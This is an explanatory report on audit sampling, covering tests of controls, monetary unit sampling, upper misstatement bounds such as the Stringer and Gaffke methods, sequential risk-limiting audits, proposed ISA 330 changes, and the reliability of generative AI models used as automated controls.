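**0.95⁶⁰ + (60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹) ≈ 0.046 + 0.145 ≈ 19%**

| Deviations found in 60 items | Chance of a result at least this good if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 42% |

The PCAOB treats two or more deviations as a sign that the risk may be unacceptable, but its example does not cover exactly one. For auditors who quantify this risk, the board gives 5% to 10% as an example. A sample with one deviation carries a 19% risk, well above that range.

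Auditors who require a sample with no deviations will often reject good controls. If clerks skip a control on only 1% of invoices, a sample of 60 will still contain at least one deviation about 45% of the time. The PCAOB regards this as a loss of efficiency, not a danger to the opinion, because the auditor responds by examining more invoices and ordinarily reaches the right conclusion.

An auditor who expects an occasional deviation can plan to test 93 items and allow one, which keeps the risk at 5%. The control with a 1% deviation rate then fails only 24% of the time. But the auditor has to choose this plan before testing starts. If the auditor tests 60 items, finds one deviation and then tests another 33 hoping to find no more, the control gets a second chance to pass, and the risk rises to about 7%.

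A 5% tolerable rate is less lax than it may sound for a company with 4 million invoices. At that rate, 200,000 invoices, worth about $40m, would go out without the comparison, but most would probably still be right, since failing to check an invoice does not make it wrong. About 7.5% of that $40m would have to be false before the misstatement reached the $3m the auditor is willing to tolerate.

That reasoning assumes that the skipped invoices resemble the others. If a clerk skips only invoices for a friend's company, the deviation rate is a poor guide to the damage. Auditors therefore have to ask why each deviation happened, and reconsider more of the audit if it was deliberate than if it was careless.

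If a missing record prevents the auditor from finding out whether a control was applied, such as whether a clerk checked an invoice, the item ordinarily counts as a deviation. When two controls work only in combination, the auditor evaluates them as one. Sampling generally does not suit controls that leave no record, such as separating cash handling from bookkeeping, so auditors have to rely on methods like observation and questioning.

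When the results do not support the planned reliance on a control, the auditor reconsiders control risk and the account testing that depended on that reliance. Auditors can use the same invoices to test both the control and the recorded amounts, but they then need the larger of the two sample sizes and must judge the two sets of results separately.

### From sixty cases to a handful

Suppose the company replaces its clerks' comparison with a rule in its billing software that blocks any invoice whose quantity differs from the shipping record or whose price differs from the price list. Clerks' checking can vary with tiredness and holidays, but a program that blocks an invoice for 12 units when the company shipped 10 will do so every time unless someone changes it. The auditor can therefore test one case of each relevant kind: a correct invoice, one with the wrong quantity and one with the wrong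 price.

Test cases for an automated control are enough only if the program the auditor tested is the one that ran all year. The evidence for that comes from *IT general controls*, the procedures that protect a company's programs and data. They govern who can access the systems, how staff approve and test program changes, and whether computer operations run completely and in the right order. If a developer could disable the automated control in March and restore it in December, a test in December would not show whether it had worked in the months between.

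People carry out many of these general controls, so auditors may still need samples. If programmers changed the billing software 80 times during the year, the auditor might select some of the changes and look for evidence that someone approved and tested each one. A failure in the change procedure can matter more than a missed invoice check, because the procedure may protect dozens of automated controls.

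Software also repeats its mistakes. A clerk's slips might affect a few invoices, but a programming fault that adds $1 to every invoice inflates sales by $4m, which equals overall materiality. The auditor could find that fault by recalculating a single invoice. Faults that affect only unusual items, such as credit notes or sales in a foreign currency, are harder to find because the auditor has to know that the program processes those items differently.

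### Carrying results into later years

The same reasoning can apply across several audits. In AS 2201, the PCAOB calls this *benchmarking*. The auditor tests an automated control thoroughly once to establish a baseline, and in later years may rely on that result without repeating the test if two conditions are met. The auditor must continue to test the general controls over access, program changes and computer operations and find them effective. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed since the baseline, for example by checking a reliable record of when programmers last compiled the program.

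An automated control can fail even if its code has not changed, because its results can depend on data stored elsewhere. Interest calculations, for example, will be wrong if someone enters the wrong figures in the rate table. Changes in the business matter too, since a control designed for positive amounts may stop working once staff start posting credits to the account. Auditors must therefore establish a new baseline from time to time, and the PCAOB leaves the interval to their judgement.

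Benchmarking works especially well for purchased software when the supplier does not let customers alter the code, because there are fewer ways the program could have changed.

Both the handful of test cases and the baseline therefore depend on the assumption that unchanged code, with unchanged settings and reference data, treats like inputs alike. This is hard to dispute for a rule that compares two numbers, but much less secure for some newer software.

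### When like inputs get different answers

The company might now use a generative AI model to read scanned delivery notes and decide whether each one supports the invoice. The same note could then pass one day and fail the next, because such models often produce their answers partly at random.

One successful test then provides almost no assurance. By the arithmetic above, at a 5% risk, a single clean item rules out only deviation rates above 95%. To rule out a rate of 5%, the auditor again needs 59 or 60 clean items, as with the clerks. Running one delivery note through the model 60 times would not meet this requirement, because it would measure how consistently the model handles that note rather than how well it handles the notes the company received during the year.

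Removing the randomness makes the model give the same answer to the same scan every time, but the model may still give different answers to two scans that look alike to a person, perhaps because of a smudge or an unfamiliar layout. With the old billing rule, the auditor could list the kinds of input that mattered and choose one case of each. That may be impossible with the model if nobody can list the kinds of input that matter to it.

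Software that learns from new data can change without a programmer requesting it. The company's approval procedure might therefore work perfectly and still provide no evidence that the model the auditor tested in June resembled the one in use in October.

If the model changed every month and the auditor wanted the same assurance about each version, the auditor would need 12 clean samples of 59, or 708 items. A single random sample from the whole year would still be valid, but it would support a conclusion only about the average failure rate for the year. Suppose one version failed on 30% of delivery notes for a month and the others never failed. The average would be 2.5%, well within the tolerable rate, yet about $20m of that month's sales would have gone out without a working check.

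Supplier updates undo purchased software's advantage in benchmarking. When a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the customer cannot alter it, but the supplier can, and the customer may not find out. The customer's change controls do not cover such updates.

The auditor may be able to use a *controls report*, in which another auditor examines the supplier's controls. A type 1 report covers their design at a particular date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Some auditors of small companies want more freedom to use these reports. In June, the New Zealand Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (NZAuASB, 2026) agreed that there were compelling reasons to allow this under its simplified standard for less complex organisations. A type 2 report could show that a supplier tests and approves its updates, but probably not that the updated model still reads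 this company's delivery notes correctly.

Companies can recover some of the old logic by specifying a fixed model version in their contract, or by running a standard set of delivery notes through the model after each update. They can also have staff review the model's decisions, which is a manual control that the auditor can test with a sample of 60. However, a reviewer's initials on a decision do not prove that the reviewer looked at the delivery note.

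The IAASB is considering this problem in its draft revision of ISA 330, the international standard on how auditors respond to the risks they have identified. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the Australian consultation paper on the draft, includes a question on whether respondents support new guidance on how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls. The guidance, in paragraphs A59 and A62 to A63, is application material, which helps auditors apply the requirements.

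### A proposal to let controls stand alone

The same draft would let auditors rely more heavily on controls. The IAASB (2026) released it on 5 August, together with drafts on audit evidence and analytical procedures, as part of a decade-long modernisation of its standards. According to the NZAuASB, the IAASB's members unanimously approved the package for consultation, and comments close on 15 December. The IAASB aims to finalise the standards in late 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). It proposes that they take effect at least 18 months after approval, so they would probably apply to financial years starting in mid-2029 or later.

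ISA 330 distinguishes tests of controls from *substantive procedures*, which auditors use to look for misstatements in the accounts themselves. Substantive procedures include tests of details and analytical procedures precise enough to detect a misstatement. Auditors must perform some of them for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low they judge the risk to be. The IAASB proposes to drop that rule.

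It also proposes to state explicitly that auditors may sometimes respond to a risk with tests of controls alone. According to the AUASB's summary, they may do so only if inherent risk is not at the higher end of the scale, the risk is not *significant* (the category that demands most attention), and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level.

The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, part of the current Australian standard, already recognises that testing controls may be the only effective response for a particular assertion. A telephone company that bills customers from automatic call records is a plausible example, since the auditor may have no independent paperwork to check. But under the current rule, the auditor still has to do some substantive work if the account is material.

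The multiplication from the audit risk model helps explain the limit on inherent risk, although it is an American illustration and not part of the draft. With no substantive work, inherent risk times control risk must be 5% or less to meet a 5% audit risk. If inherent risk is 100%, control risk can be at most 5%, which is lower than any figure in the PCAOB's table. If inherent risk is 30%, a control risk of about 17% would be enough, which is more plausible for a well-run system.

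One argument for the change is that the present rule discourages auditors from studying controls. In an earlier consultation on the risk assessment standard, ISA 315, the Institute of Public Accountants, an Australian professional body, argued that many auditors are reluctant to spend scarce fees on understanding controls. Because auditors cannot rely on control tests alone, they often think it more efficient to skip them. Under the draft, control tests could sometimes replace other work instead of adding to it.

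The IAASB reasons that a revised ISA 315 has made risk assessment more robust, so auditors have less need of a blanket rule. *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), the consultation document from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), expects the package to make audit work more focused and consistent. The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB, 2026), which oversees the IAASB, welcomed the move towards controls before the consultation opened, noting that people expect auditors to assess a company's controls and identify serious deficiencies in them.

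The argument for keeping the rule is that it protects investors from the auditor's own mistakes. An auditor might wrongly decide that a company's refunds, though material in total, carry no risk of material misstatement. Under the present rule, the auditor still has to examine the refunds in some way and might discover the mistake. Under the draft, the auditor could skip that examination because of the same mistaken judgement.

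To compensate, the IAASB would strengthen ISA 315 and require auditors to evaluate, near the end of the audit, whether their evidence is sufficient. That should catch some oversights, but the evaluators may well be the same people who misjudged the risk. The XRB expects auditors to put more effort into documenting their reasons when they test only controls, or do no substantive work on a material item. It also expects the costs of the new standards to burden small firms more.

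The PIOB reported that the IAASB had discussed the rule at length and had considered keeping, modifying or removing it. The PIOB urged the board to hear from regulators, and encouraged it to ask them specifically about auditors who rely too much on IT general controls. It also wanted the board to consider cases where a control-based approach would be impracticable or inefficient.

Reliance on general controls matters more when they support an account that the auditor does not otherwise examine. The draft would clarify that indirect controls, including IT general controls, can fail without affecting the auditor's conclusion about the controls that depend on them. This is sensible when, for instance, a company forgot to disable a former employee's login but its logs show that nobody used it. But it also gives an auditor under time pressure a way to explain away a more serious failure. Combined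 with the proposal on relying on controls alone, it might lead an auditor to accept a material account based on a few test cases and general controls with known faults.

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330* (2017), the current British version, requires more persuasive evidence as the assessed risk rises. However, the draft's limits on using control tests alone depend on the risk in the account, not on the kind of software that processes it. Routine sales at fixed prices might qualify for control tests alone whether a fixed rule or a frequently updated AI model checks the invoices. An auditor would have to recognise that difference when deciding whether the control had reduced the risk enough.

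## How a sample is drawn and projected to the whole

The auditor of the example company has to compare some of its 4 million invoices with other evidence, unless controls and analytical procedures have already reduced the risk far enough. ISA 530 is the international standard for choosing those invoices and drawing a conclusion from them. The Irish edition is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), and the newer British edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), has the same requirements. Under the standard, the auditor decides the test's purpose and population, chooses a sample size, selects and tests the items, investigates any errors, projects them to the population and evaluates the result.

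### What the test can find

The auditor first defines the purpose of the test, because it determines what counts as a misstatement. Suppose the auditor asks customers how much they owed on 31 December. A customer who sent a payment on 30 December will report a lower balance than the company, which received the money in January. IAASA does not regard this difference as a misstatement. Crediting a payment to the wrong customer is a mistake, but it does not change the total that customers owe, so the auditor may leave it out of this test and consider it elsewhere, for instance when assessing the risk of fraud.

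The purpose also determines the population. To find out whether the company overstated its sales, the auditor can pick recorded invoices and compare each one with the delivery note and the price list. This test cannot find a sale that the company never recorded, because the sample comes only from recorded invoices. The PCAOB advises auditors to look for omissions in a source that would include the missing items. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor can pick shipping documents and look for the matching invoices. To find unrecorded purchases, the auditor can pick payments made after year end and check whether the company already owed the money at year end.

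The auditor also needs evidence that the list of invoices is complete, such as a check that it adds up to the $800m in the accounts. Conclusions from the sample apply only to the list the auditor drew it from.

### Why 800 invoices

Monetary unit sampling treats the $800m as 800 million separate dollars and gives each one the same chance of selection. If $3m of the sales, the tolerable misstatement, are fictitious, then 0.375% of the dollars are fictitious and a dollar picked at random has a 99.625% chance of being genuine. The chance that *n* selected dollars are all genuine is 0.99625ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−0.00375n).

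The auditor wants that chance to be no higher than TD, the acceptable risk for the test of details, which comes from the audit risk model. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

**n = −ln(TD) × book value ÷ tolerable misstatement**

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm and the book value is the recorded total. The three values of TD from the earlier examples give very different amounts of work:

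| TD | −ln(TD) | Invoices to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.00 | about 800 |
| 20% | 1.61 | about 430 |
| 55% | 0.60 | about 160 |

The auditor used the same reasoning to choose 60 items for the test of controls, where the tolerable rate was 5% and 3.00 ÷ 0.05 is 60. This sample is much larger because the auditor is looking for a false share of only 0.375%.

As in the test of controls, the number of invoices does not appear in the formula, because the chance of selecting a false dollar depends only on the share of dollars that are false. Population size matters when the sample is a large part of the population. In a control test with a 5% tolerable rate, a population of 100 items would require a clean sample of 45 instead of about 60. As the auditor sets clean items aside, the failures become a larger share of what remains, so the auditor is more likely to find one. Testing 45 of 100 items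 is still a lot of work, and IAASA notes that other ways of gathering evidence may be more efficient for small populations.

The total amount of money affects the sample size. If sales doubled to $1.6bn and the tolerable misstatement stayed at $3m, the auditor would need 1,600 invoices. If the tolerable misstatement also doubled, to $6m, 800 would still be enough.

### Every millionth dollar

Dividing $800m by 800 gives a sampling interval of $1m. The auditor lists the invoices with a running total and has a computer pick a random starting point in the first $1m, for example dollar 372,418. The auditor selects that dollar and every millionth dollar after it (1,372,418, 2,372,418 and so on). If one invoice takes the running total from $372,290 to $372,600, it contains the first selected dollar, so the auditor examines the whole $310 invoice.

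Larger invoices are more likely to contain a selected dollar. An invoice for $200 has a 1 in 5,000 chance, one for $20,000 has a 1 in 50 chance, and one for $1m or more is certain to be in the sample. Auditors can instead take out the largest items first and examine all of them. The PCAOB suggests this for items that could each contain a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount, which are then excluded from the sampled population. If 20 invoices of at least $1m made up $50m of the company's sales, the auditor would examine all 20 and select 750 from the remaining $750m. For simplicity, the calculations below assume the company has no invoices that large.

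Monetary unit sampling is good at finding overstatements, because inflating an invoice also makes it more likely to be selected. A $200 sale recorded as $20,000 is 100 times more likely to be selected than if it had been recorded correctly. The method is a poor way to look for understated sales, since recording a $20,000 sale as $200 makes it 100 times less likely to be selected.

Auditors can also direct their effort by *stratification*, dividing the population into groups of similar items and sampling each group separately. They might group unpaid invoices by age, because customers are less likely to pay old ones. Samples from uniform groups can be smaller in total than one sample from a mixed population, but each result applies only to its own group. In IAASA's example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value. An auditor who samples only those items still needs other evidence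 about the remaining 10% of the value, unless it is immaterial.

Selecting items at fixed intervals can produce an unrepresentative sample if the records follow a pattern. For example, if a payroll lists workers in teams of 50 with the supervisor first, an auditor who takes every 50th name will get either all supervisors or none. A block of consecutive items, such as all of March's invoices, is rarely a suitable sample because those items tend to resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the year's.

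### Missing documents and convenient explanations

The auditor tests every selected item. If the test does not apply to an item, such as a properly cancelled cheque in a test of payment approvals, the auditor examines a replacement. If a document is lost, the auditor should first try another test, such as looking for the customer's later payment. If no suitable alternative exists, ISA 530 requires the auditor to count the item as a misstatement. Without this rule, a company could hide a false invoice by losing the paperwork. The PCAOB lets American auditors leave such an item unexamined if counting it as misstated would not change their conclusion, but they must consider why the document is missing and whether that casts doubt on the honesty of managers or employees.

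Suppose the auditor finds two errors among the 800 invoices. A $200 invoice is $80 too high, which is 40% of its value, and a $500 invoice is $50 too high, which is 10%. The auditor has to find out what caused the errors. If both came from the same warehouse, the auditor may identify all of that warehouse's invoices and test more of them. If someone inflated the invoices deliberately, the auditor must consider what else that person could have changed.

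Managers may say that the $80 mistake was isolated, perhaps made by a temporary clerk covering for a colleague one afternoon. ISA 530 calls an error that is demonstrably not representative of the population an *anomaly*, and auditors may leave it out when they project errors to the whole. But the standard describes such cases as "extremely rare". The auditor must do additional work to establish, with a high degree of certainty, that the error does not affect the rest of the population, which here could mean examining every invoice the clerk handled. If the company does not correct an anomaly, the auditor still counts it at its own amount.

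The odds of selection justify this strictness. If the $200 invoice were the only wrong one among 4 million, the auditor would have had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding it. It is much more likely that the company has other wrong invoices and the auditor happened to select one of them. Almost every error also has a particular cause, such as a new employee or a busy day, so an auditor who accepted such explanations without further work could dismiss nearly every error in the sample.

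### From $130 to $500,000

Each selected dollar represents the $1m interval from which it came. One of the two errors made its invoice 40% too high, so the auditor projects 40% of $1m, or $400,000. The other made its invoice 10% too high, which adds $100,000. The *projected misstatement* is therefore $500,000, although the auditor has found only $130 of actual errors. If the company corrects only those two invoices, almost all of the estimated misstatement remains.

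An auditor who gives every item an equal chance of selection can use simpler arithmetic. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor examines every twentieth item out of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements. Multiplying by 20 gives a projected misstatement of $60,000. This method does not suit the sample here because larger invoices were more likely to be in it. Since the auditor examined one invoice in 5,000, the method would multiply $130 by 5,000 and project $650,000.

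IAASA calls the projected misstatement, plus any anomalies, the auditor's best estimate of the misstatement in the population. It may still be too rough to determine the exact correction the company should record.

### Why the sample fails

The example company's sample does not support the conclusion that the misstatement is below the tolerable $3m, even though the projected $0.5m is only a sixth of that amount. In a PCAOB example with a slightly higher ratio, the projected misstatement is $10,000 and the tolerable amount is $50,000. The PCAOB considers that the auditor may be reasonably assured by this result if the sample was appropriate.

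To see why, the auditor needs the *upper misstatement limit*, the amount that the total misstatement is unlikely to exceed. A common way to calculate it is the *Stringer bound*, which starts from a sample with no errors. At 95% confidence, a clean sample of this size rules out a misstatement above about 3.00 intervals, or $3m. If the sample contained one entirely false dollar, the limit would rise by 1.75 intervals, and another would add 1.55 more. For a partly overstated invoice, the auditor adds the same percentage of the increase, starting with the invoice that has the largest percentage error:

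**$1m × [3.00 + (1.75 × 0.4) + (1.55 × 0.1)] ≈ $3.85m**

This is more than $3m, so the sample fails. The auditor chose 800 invoices because that was the smallest sample that would pass with no errors. The calculation starts with a $3m allowance for errors that even a clean sample could have missed. That allowance already equals the tolerable amount, so almost any error in the sample will push the limit too high.

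As in the test of controls, a plan that allows no errors keeps the risk of accepting a misstated population low but often rejects a good one. Both mistakes are forms of sampling risk. The chance that all 800 invoices are correct depends on the total misstatement and on how the company's errors are distributed:

| Actual misstatement in sales | Chance of a clean sample if the false invoices are entirely fictitious | Chance of a clean sample if each wrong invoice is 25% too high |
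|---|---|---|
| $0.25m | 78% | 37% |
| $0.5m | 61% | 14% |
| $1m | 37% | 2% |
| $3m | 5% | less than 0.001% |

If the company's sales were overstated by only $0.5m, through invoices that were each 25% too high, the sample would fail 86% of the time, even though the error would be too small to matter to an investor. A failure therefore shows only that the auditor has too little evidence to rule out a material misstatement of sales.

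An auditor who expects some errors should plan a larger sample. With 1,030 invoices, the interval falls to about $777,000. The same two errors would then give an upper limit of 3.85 × $777,000, or about $2.99m, and the sample would pass. A larger sample will tend to find slightly more errors, so a cautious auditor would plan for more than 1,030. Under IAASA's guidance, the auditor may conclude that the sampling risk is too high if the projected misstatement is greater than the auditor expected when choosing the sample size. Here the auditor expected no misstatement and found $0.5m.

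After a failure, the auditor can ask managers to investigate the errors, look for others and correct the accounts. The auditor can also do more testing. But adding invoices until the limit falls below $3m gives the population repeated chances to pass, as in the test of controls, and the calculation behind the 95% does not allow for repeated chances.

### Can the auditor trust the upper limit?

The usual textbook method for a confidence limit works much worse here than the Stringer bound. It takes the average error in the sample, adds a margin based on how much the errors vary, and assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve. For the two errors among 800 invoices, it gives an upper limit of about $1.2m. For a sample with no errors, it gives zero, as if the auditor had proved that all 4 million invoices were right. The method fails because nearly all the invoices have no error and a few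 may have large ones. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the same problem in election audits, where errors are usually zero or small but can be large.

The Stringer bound usually errs on the side of caution. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) describes it as frequently used but too conservative, and proposes an alternative based on *empirical likelihood*, which derives its limits from the errors in the sample without assuming a bell curve. The table above shows how cautious the Stringer bound can be. If $3m of misstatement came from invoices that were each 25% too high, the upper limit would fall below $3m only when the sample was clean. That happens about once in 160,000 samples, although the auditor meant to accept a risk of one in 20. The bound allows for the possibility that undetected errors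 are entirely fictitious invoices, and a clean sample gives the auditor no information about the size of those errors.

Auditors used the Stringer bound for decades before mathematicians established much about it. Pap and van Zuijlen (1996), in *On the asymptotic behaviour of the Stringer bound*, reported that nobody had rigorously proved the bound correct or found a counterexample. They also proved that it is conservative for large samples if the confidence level is at least 50%. Below that level it errs in the other direction, as Pap and van Zuijlen (2000) explain in *Modified Stringer bounds*. An auditor who accepts a TD of 55% has a confidence level of only 45%, so the bound can be too low, and the true risk of accepting a misstated population can exceed the planned 55%.

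Pap and van Zuijlen also examined an "all or nothing" method, which has the correct confidence level for samples of any size. The auditor uses a random number to count each partly wrong dollar as either wholly right or wholly wrong. The dollar from the invoice that was 40% too high would have a 40% chance of counting as wrong. The sample in the example passes only if both dollars count as right, which has a 54% chance of happening. However, few auditors would want to explain to a regulator that their conclusion depended on a random number, and an auditor who disliked the result might be tempted to draw another number.

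In 2005, Norbert Gaffke proposed a method that avoids this. The auditor adds one entirely false dollar to the sample, gives the 801 percentage errors random weights that sum to one, and calculates the weighted average. Repeating this with new weights produces a range of averages. The upper limit is the value that 95% of them fall below, multiplied by the book value. In the example, the limit is about $3.60m, which is lower than the Stringer limit of $3.85m but still above $3m.

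The validity of Gaffke's method was a conjecture until July 2026, when Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved that the underlying test is valid for every sample size. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, showed that the resulting limits are about as tight as the bell-curve method's in large samples and avoid its failures in small ones. They also proved that Gaffke's test can be improved in some cases, although this has not yet produced a generally tighter limit. The guarantee covers overstatements of up to 100% and requires independent selections, so an auditor who wants to rely on it needs to pick each of the 800 dollars independently at random rather than take every millionth one.

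Gaffke's limits used to be awkward to calculate, but *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides free software that calculates them in less than a millisecond. In tests with up to 30 items, each with one of three possible values, Gaffke's interval was the narrowest of those that achieved their stated confidence level. It was 17% to 20% narrower than its closest competitor. The tests did not include the Stringer bound, but they did include Student's t, the standard bell-curve method for small samples. For one population, its 95% interval contained the true average only 31% of the time with a sample size of 30. When errors are very rare, most samples contain none, and the t interval then shrinks to a single point.

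### Using what the auditor already believes

The auditor can also use the Bayesian reasoning described earlier to set the sample size. The auditor begins with a *prior*, which describes how likely different amounts of misstatement are before any sampling. Suppose that, after assessing inherent risk and controls, the auditor believes there is a 30% chance that sales are overstated by more than $3m. One simple prior that fits this belief is an exponential curve, in which larger misstatements are less likely than smaller ones.

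With this prior, about 478 clean invoices bring the probability of a misstatement above $3m down to 5%. The auditor who ignored prior beliefs needed 800, about 320 more. The audit risk model gives the same sample size as the prior, because 5% ÷ 30% is a TD of about 17%, and the formula for *n* then gives 478. With the prior, however, the auditor can interpret the 5% as the probability that the misstatement exceeds $3m.

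But that probability depends on the shape of the prior as well as on the 30%. If the auditor considered only two possibilities, no error or an error of exactly $3m, as Leslie did in the earlier examples, the same 478 clean invoices would leave a risk of 6.7%. And if the auditor was too optimistic about the company's controls, the 320 imaginary invoices would make the risk look lower than it is.

Some Bayesian auditors use a neutral prior to avoid this dependence on judgement, but it does not give Gaffke's guarantee that the limits will be right as often as the stated percentage for every population. In Abraham's comparison, a 95% Bayesian interval with a common neutral prior never contained the true average for some populations. One was a population of all zeros, which the interval missed because its lower end is always slightly above zero. This would not worry an auditor who only wants an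 upper limit on misstatement.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

With a fixed sample, the auditor has to choose between 800 and 1,030 invoices before knowing how many errors there will be. *Sequential* methods let the auditor look at the results after each invoice and decide whether to continue. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts these methods from election audits. After each item, the auditor calculates a range for the misstated share of the account, and stops once the range is narrow enough. The procedure limits the probability that any of these ranges excludes the true share, so looking early does not increase the risk.

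The mathematics works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that sales are overstated by at least $3m. The odds are set so that, if the claim is true, the auditor cannot expect to make money, and so the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore reject the claim at a risk of 5%, however many invoices they checked to get there.

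Suppose the auditor bets the whole stake each time and picks every dollar independently at random. Each correct invoice then increases the stake by about 0.38%, so it takes 798 correct invoices to reach $20, almost the same number as in the fixed sample. An invoice that is 40% too high cuts the stake by about 40%. After 800 invoices with the two errors from the example, the auditor would have about $10.90, which is not enough to stop, but the auditor may continue sampling. If the next 162 invoices are all correct, the stake passes $20 and the audit can stop at 962 invoices.

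An auditor who bets everything loses the whole stake on a single fictitious invoice and can never recover. Betting only half the stake would prevent this, but the auditor would then need nearly 1,600 correct invoices to reach $20. Shekhar and colleagues therefore adjust the size of each bet to the errors found so far.

Their method can also use software's predictions of the error in each item. If the predictions are known to be accurate within certain limits, the auditor can select items in proportion to both their value and their predicted error. If the accuracy is unknown, the auditor still selects by value and uses the predictions only to reduce random variation in the results. The calculation gives the predictions less weight if they are unrelated to the actual errors. Poor predictions may save little or no work, but they do not invalidate the conclusion.

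There is little evidence of how much work this would save in a real audit. Shekhar and colleagues, funded by the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested their method mainly on simulated transactions. Selecting by value allowed them to stop earlier than selecting every item with equal probability, and good predictions reduced the work further. But in most of these simulations they stopped when the range for the misstatement was 5% of the account's value. For the example company, that is $40m, ten times overall materiality. An auditor looking for $3m in $800m needs a much narrower range, and could need to test many more items.

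More recently, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applied similar methods to audit dataset labels, with an upper limit that holds at every stage of the audit.

### Sampling by judgement

ISA 530 lets the auditor choose between statistical and non-statistical sampling, so none of this mathematics is required. It defines sampling as *statistical* only if the auditor both selects the items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. An auditor who selects at random but judges the results by experience is using non-statistical sampling.

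The PCAOB also accepts both. It leaves statistical sampling optional because firms have to pay to train their staff, design each sample to meet the statistical requirements and select the items properly. Statistical sampling lets auditors measure the sampling risk and avoid testing more than they need. The board expects a properly designed non-statistical sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger. At the example company, a random sample of 100 dollars would miss $3m of fictitious sales 69% of the time, and there is no reason to think that 100 invoices picked by judgement would reliably do better.

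Auditors who do not use random selection often use *haphazard* selection, in which they pick items without a system while trying to avoid bias. Avoiding bias is hard because they may unconsciously skip invoices that are difficult to find, or the first and last entries on a page. IAASA rules out haphazard selection for statistical sampling because nobody knows the probability of selecting each item. According to ICAS's *FRC's thematic review of audit sampling*, the British regulator permits it for non-statistical samples but advocates random selection.

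In practice the two approaches overlap. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* found that most of the large firms it examined had built their methods on similar statistical models, but ended up with substantially different methods after adding their own guidance and preferences. Under the formula, a TD of 5% requires 800 invoices and a TD of 20% requires 430, but the auditor still has to justify the choice between them. The FRC found that auditors often did not record enough evidence for such judgements.

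## Testing every transaction with software

The auditor of the example company examines about 800 of its 4 million invoices, because a person needs several minutes to compare an invoice with a signed delivery note. Software can compare an invoice with another line in the company's own records in a fraction of a second, so the auditor can run that check on every invoice, which is called *full-population testing*. The software flags an item as an *exception* if it breaks a rule or looks unusual.

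Testing every item removes sampling risk because no untested items remain that could differ from the sample. But the records may still be false or incomplete, the test may be the wrong one, and the software may flag more exceptions than auditors have time to investigate.

### What software can check

Many of these tests match records. Suppose the company's files of orders, deliveries, invoices and payments all include an order number. The software links the files by that number and flags any invoice that has no delivery, bills more units than the company shipped, or differs from what the customer paid. It can also search the deliveries for goods that the company never billed.

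Other tests recalculate amounts. Multiplying every quantity by its list price would expose the programming fault described earlier, which adds $1 to each invoice.

Auditors also screen *journal entries*, which staff make directly in the company's ledger, often to adjust the accounts at year end. A manager can inflate profit with a few journal entries and avoid the controls over ordinary sales. A typical screen picks out entries posted at odd hours, for unusual amounts, or to accounts seldom used together.

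When the PCAOB introduced new American rules for this work in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), it reported that auditors mostly analyse revenue and unpaid customer balances, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments. They do this mainly to find where the risks are. An analysis of all sales might show, for instance, that one location deserves more attention. Some auditors also use the results as evidence that the recorded amounts are right, and for that purpose the test must meet a much higher standard.

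### Complete coverage, weaker evidence

Testing a small sample against good evidence can be more useful than testing every transaction against poor evidence. The sales manager in the earlier example invented customers and falsified the shipping records to agree with the sales. If the auditor matched all 4 million invoices against those records, every fictitious sale would pass. If $3m of sales were fictitious, a random sample of 800 dollars would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and an auditor who looked for evidence outside the company might discover that the customer did not exist.

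False and incomplete records are both sources of non-sampling risk. Comparing the company's files with one another will not reveal unpaid bills that it kept out of its systems entirely.

Some commenters asked the PCAOB whether an auditor who matched all invoices to shipments and found no exceptions had done enough. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary, but added that the auditor might also need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts. The FRC, the British regulator, likewise warned in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that an AI tool's results may cover a whole population but be less conclusive about each item than traditional work. It thinks comparing the two kinds of evidence numerically may be impossible.

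The audit risk model gives a rough idea of how much sampling is still needed. Suppose the auditor relies on no controls and puts the chance that the match would miss a $3m misstatement at 10%. The acceptable risk in the test of details then rises from 5% to 50%, and the sample shrinks from 800 invoices to about 185. If the chance is 50%, the auditor needs about 610 invoices. The auditor cannot use the match to choose between 10% and 50%, because falsified records that agree with one another produce the same clean result as genuine ones.

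### What 23,580 exceptions contain

Suppose 0.1% of the company's invoices are misstated. The match flags 90% of these, but it also flags 0.5% of the correct invoices because of split deliveries, exchange rates and discounts missing from the price list.

| | All invoices | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated | 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 |
| Correct | 3,996,000 | 19,980 | 3,976,020 |
| Total | 4,000,000 | 23,580 | 3,976,420 |

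Only about 15% of the exceptions are misstatements, even though the match classified more than 99% of the invoices correctly. Correct invoices outnumber misstated ones by 999 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false exceptions than real ones. Investigating every exception at ten minutes each would take 3,930 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people.

The number of exceptions is also a poor guide to the number of errors:

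| Share of invoices misstated | Exceptions | Share of exceptions that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20,358 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 23,580 | 15% |
| 1% | 55,800 | 65% |

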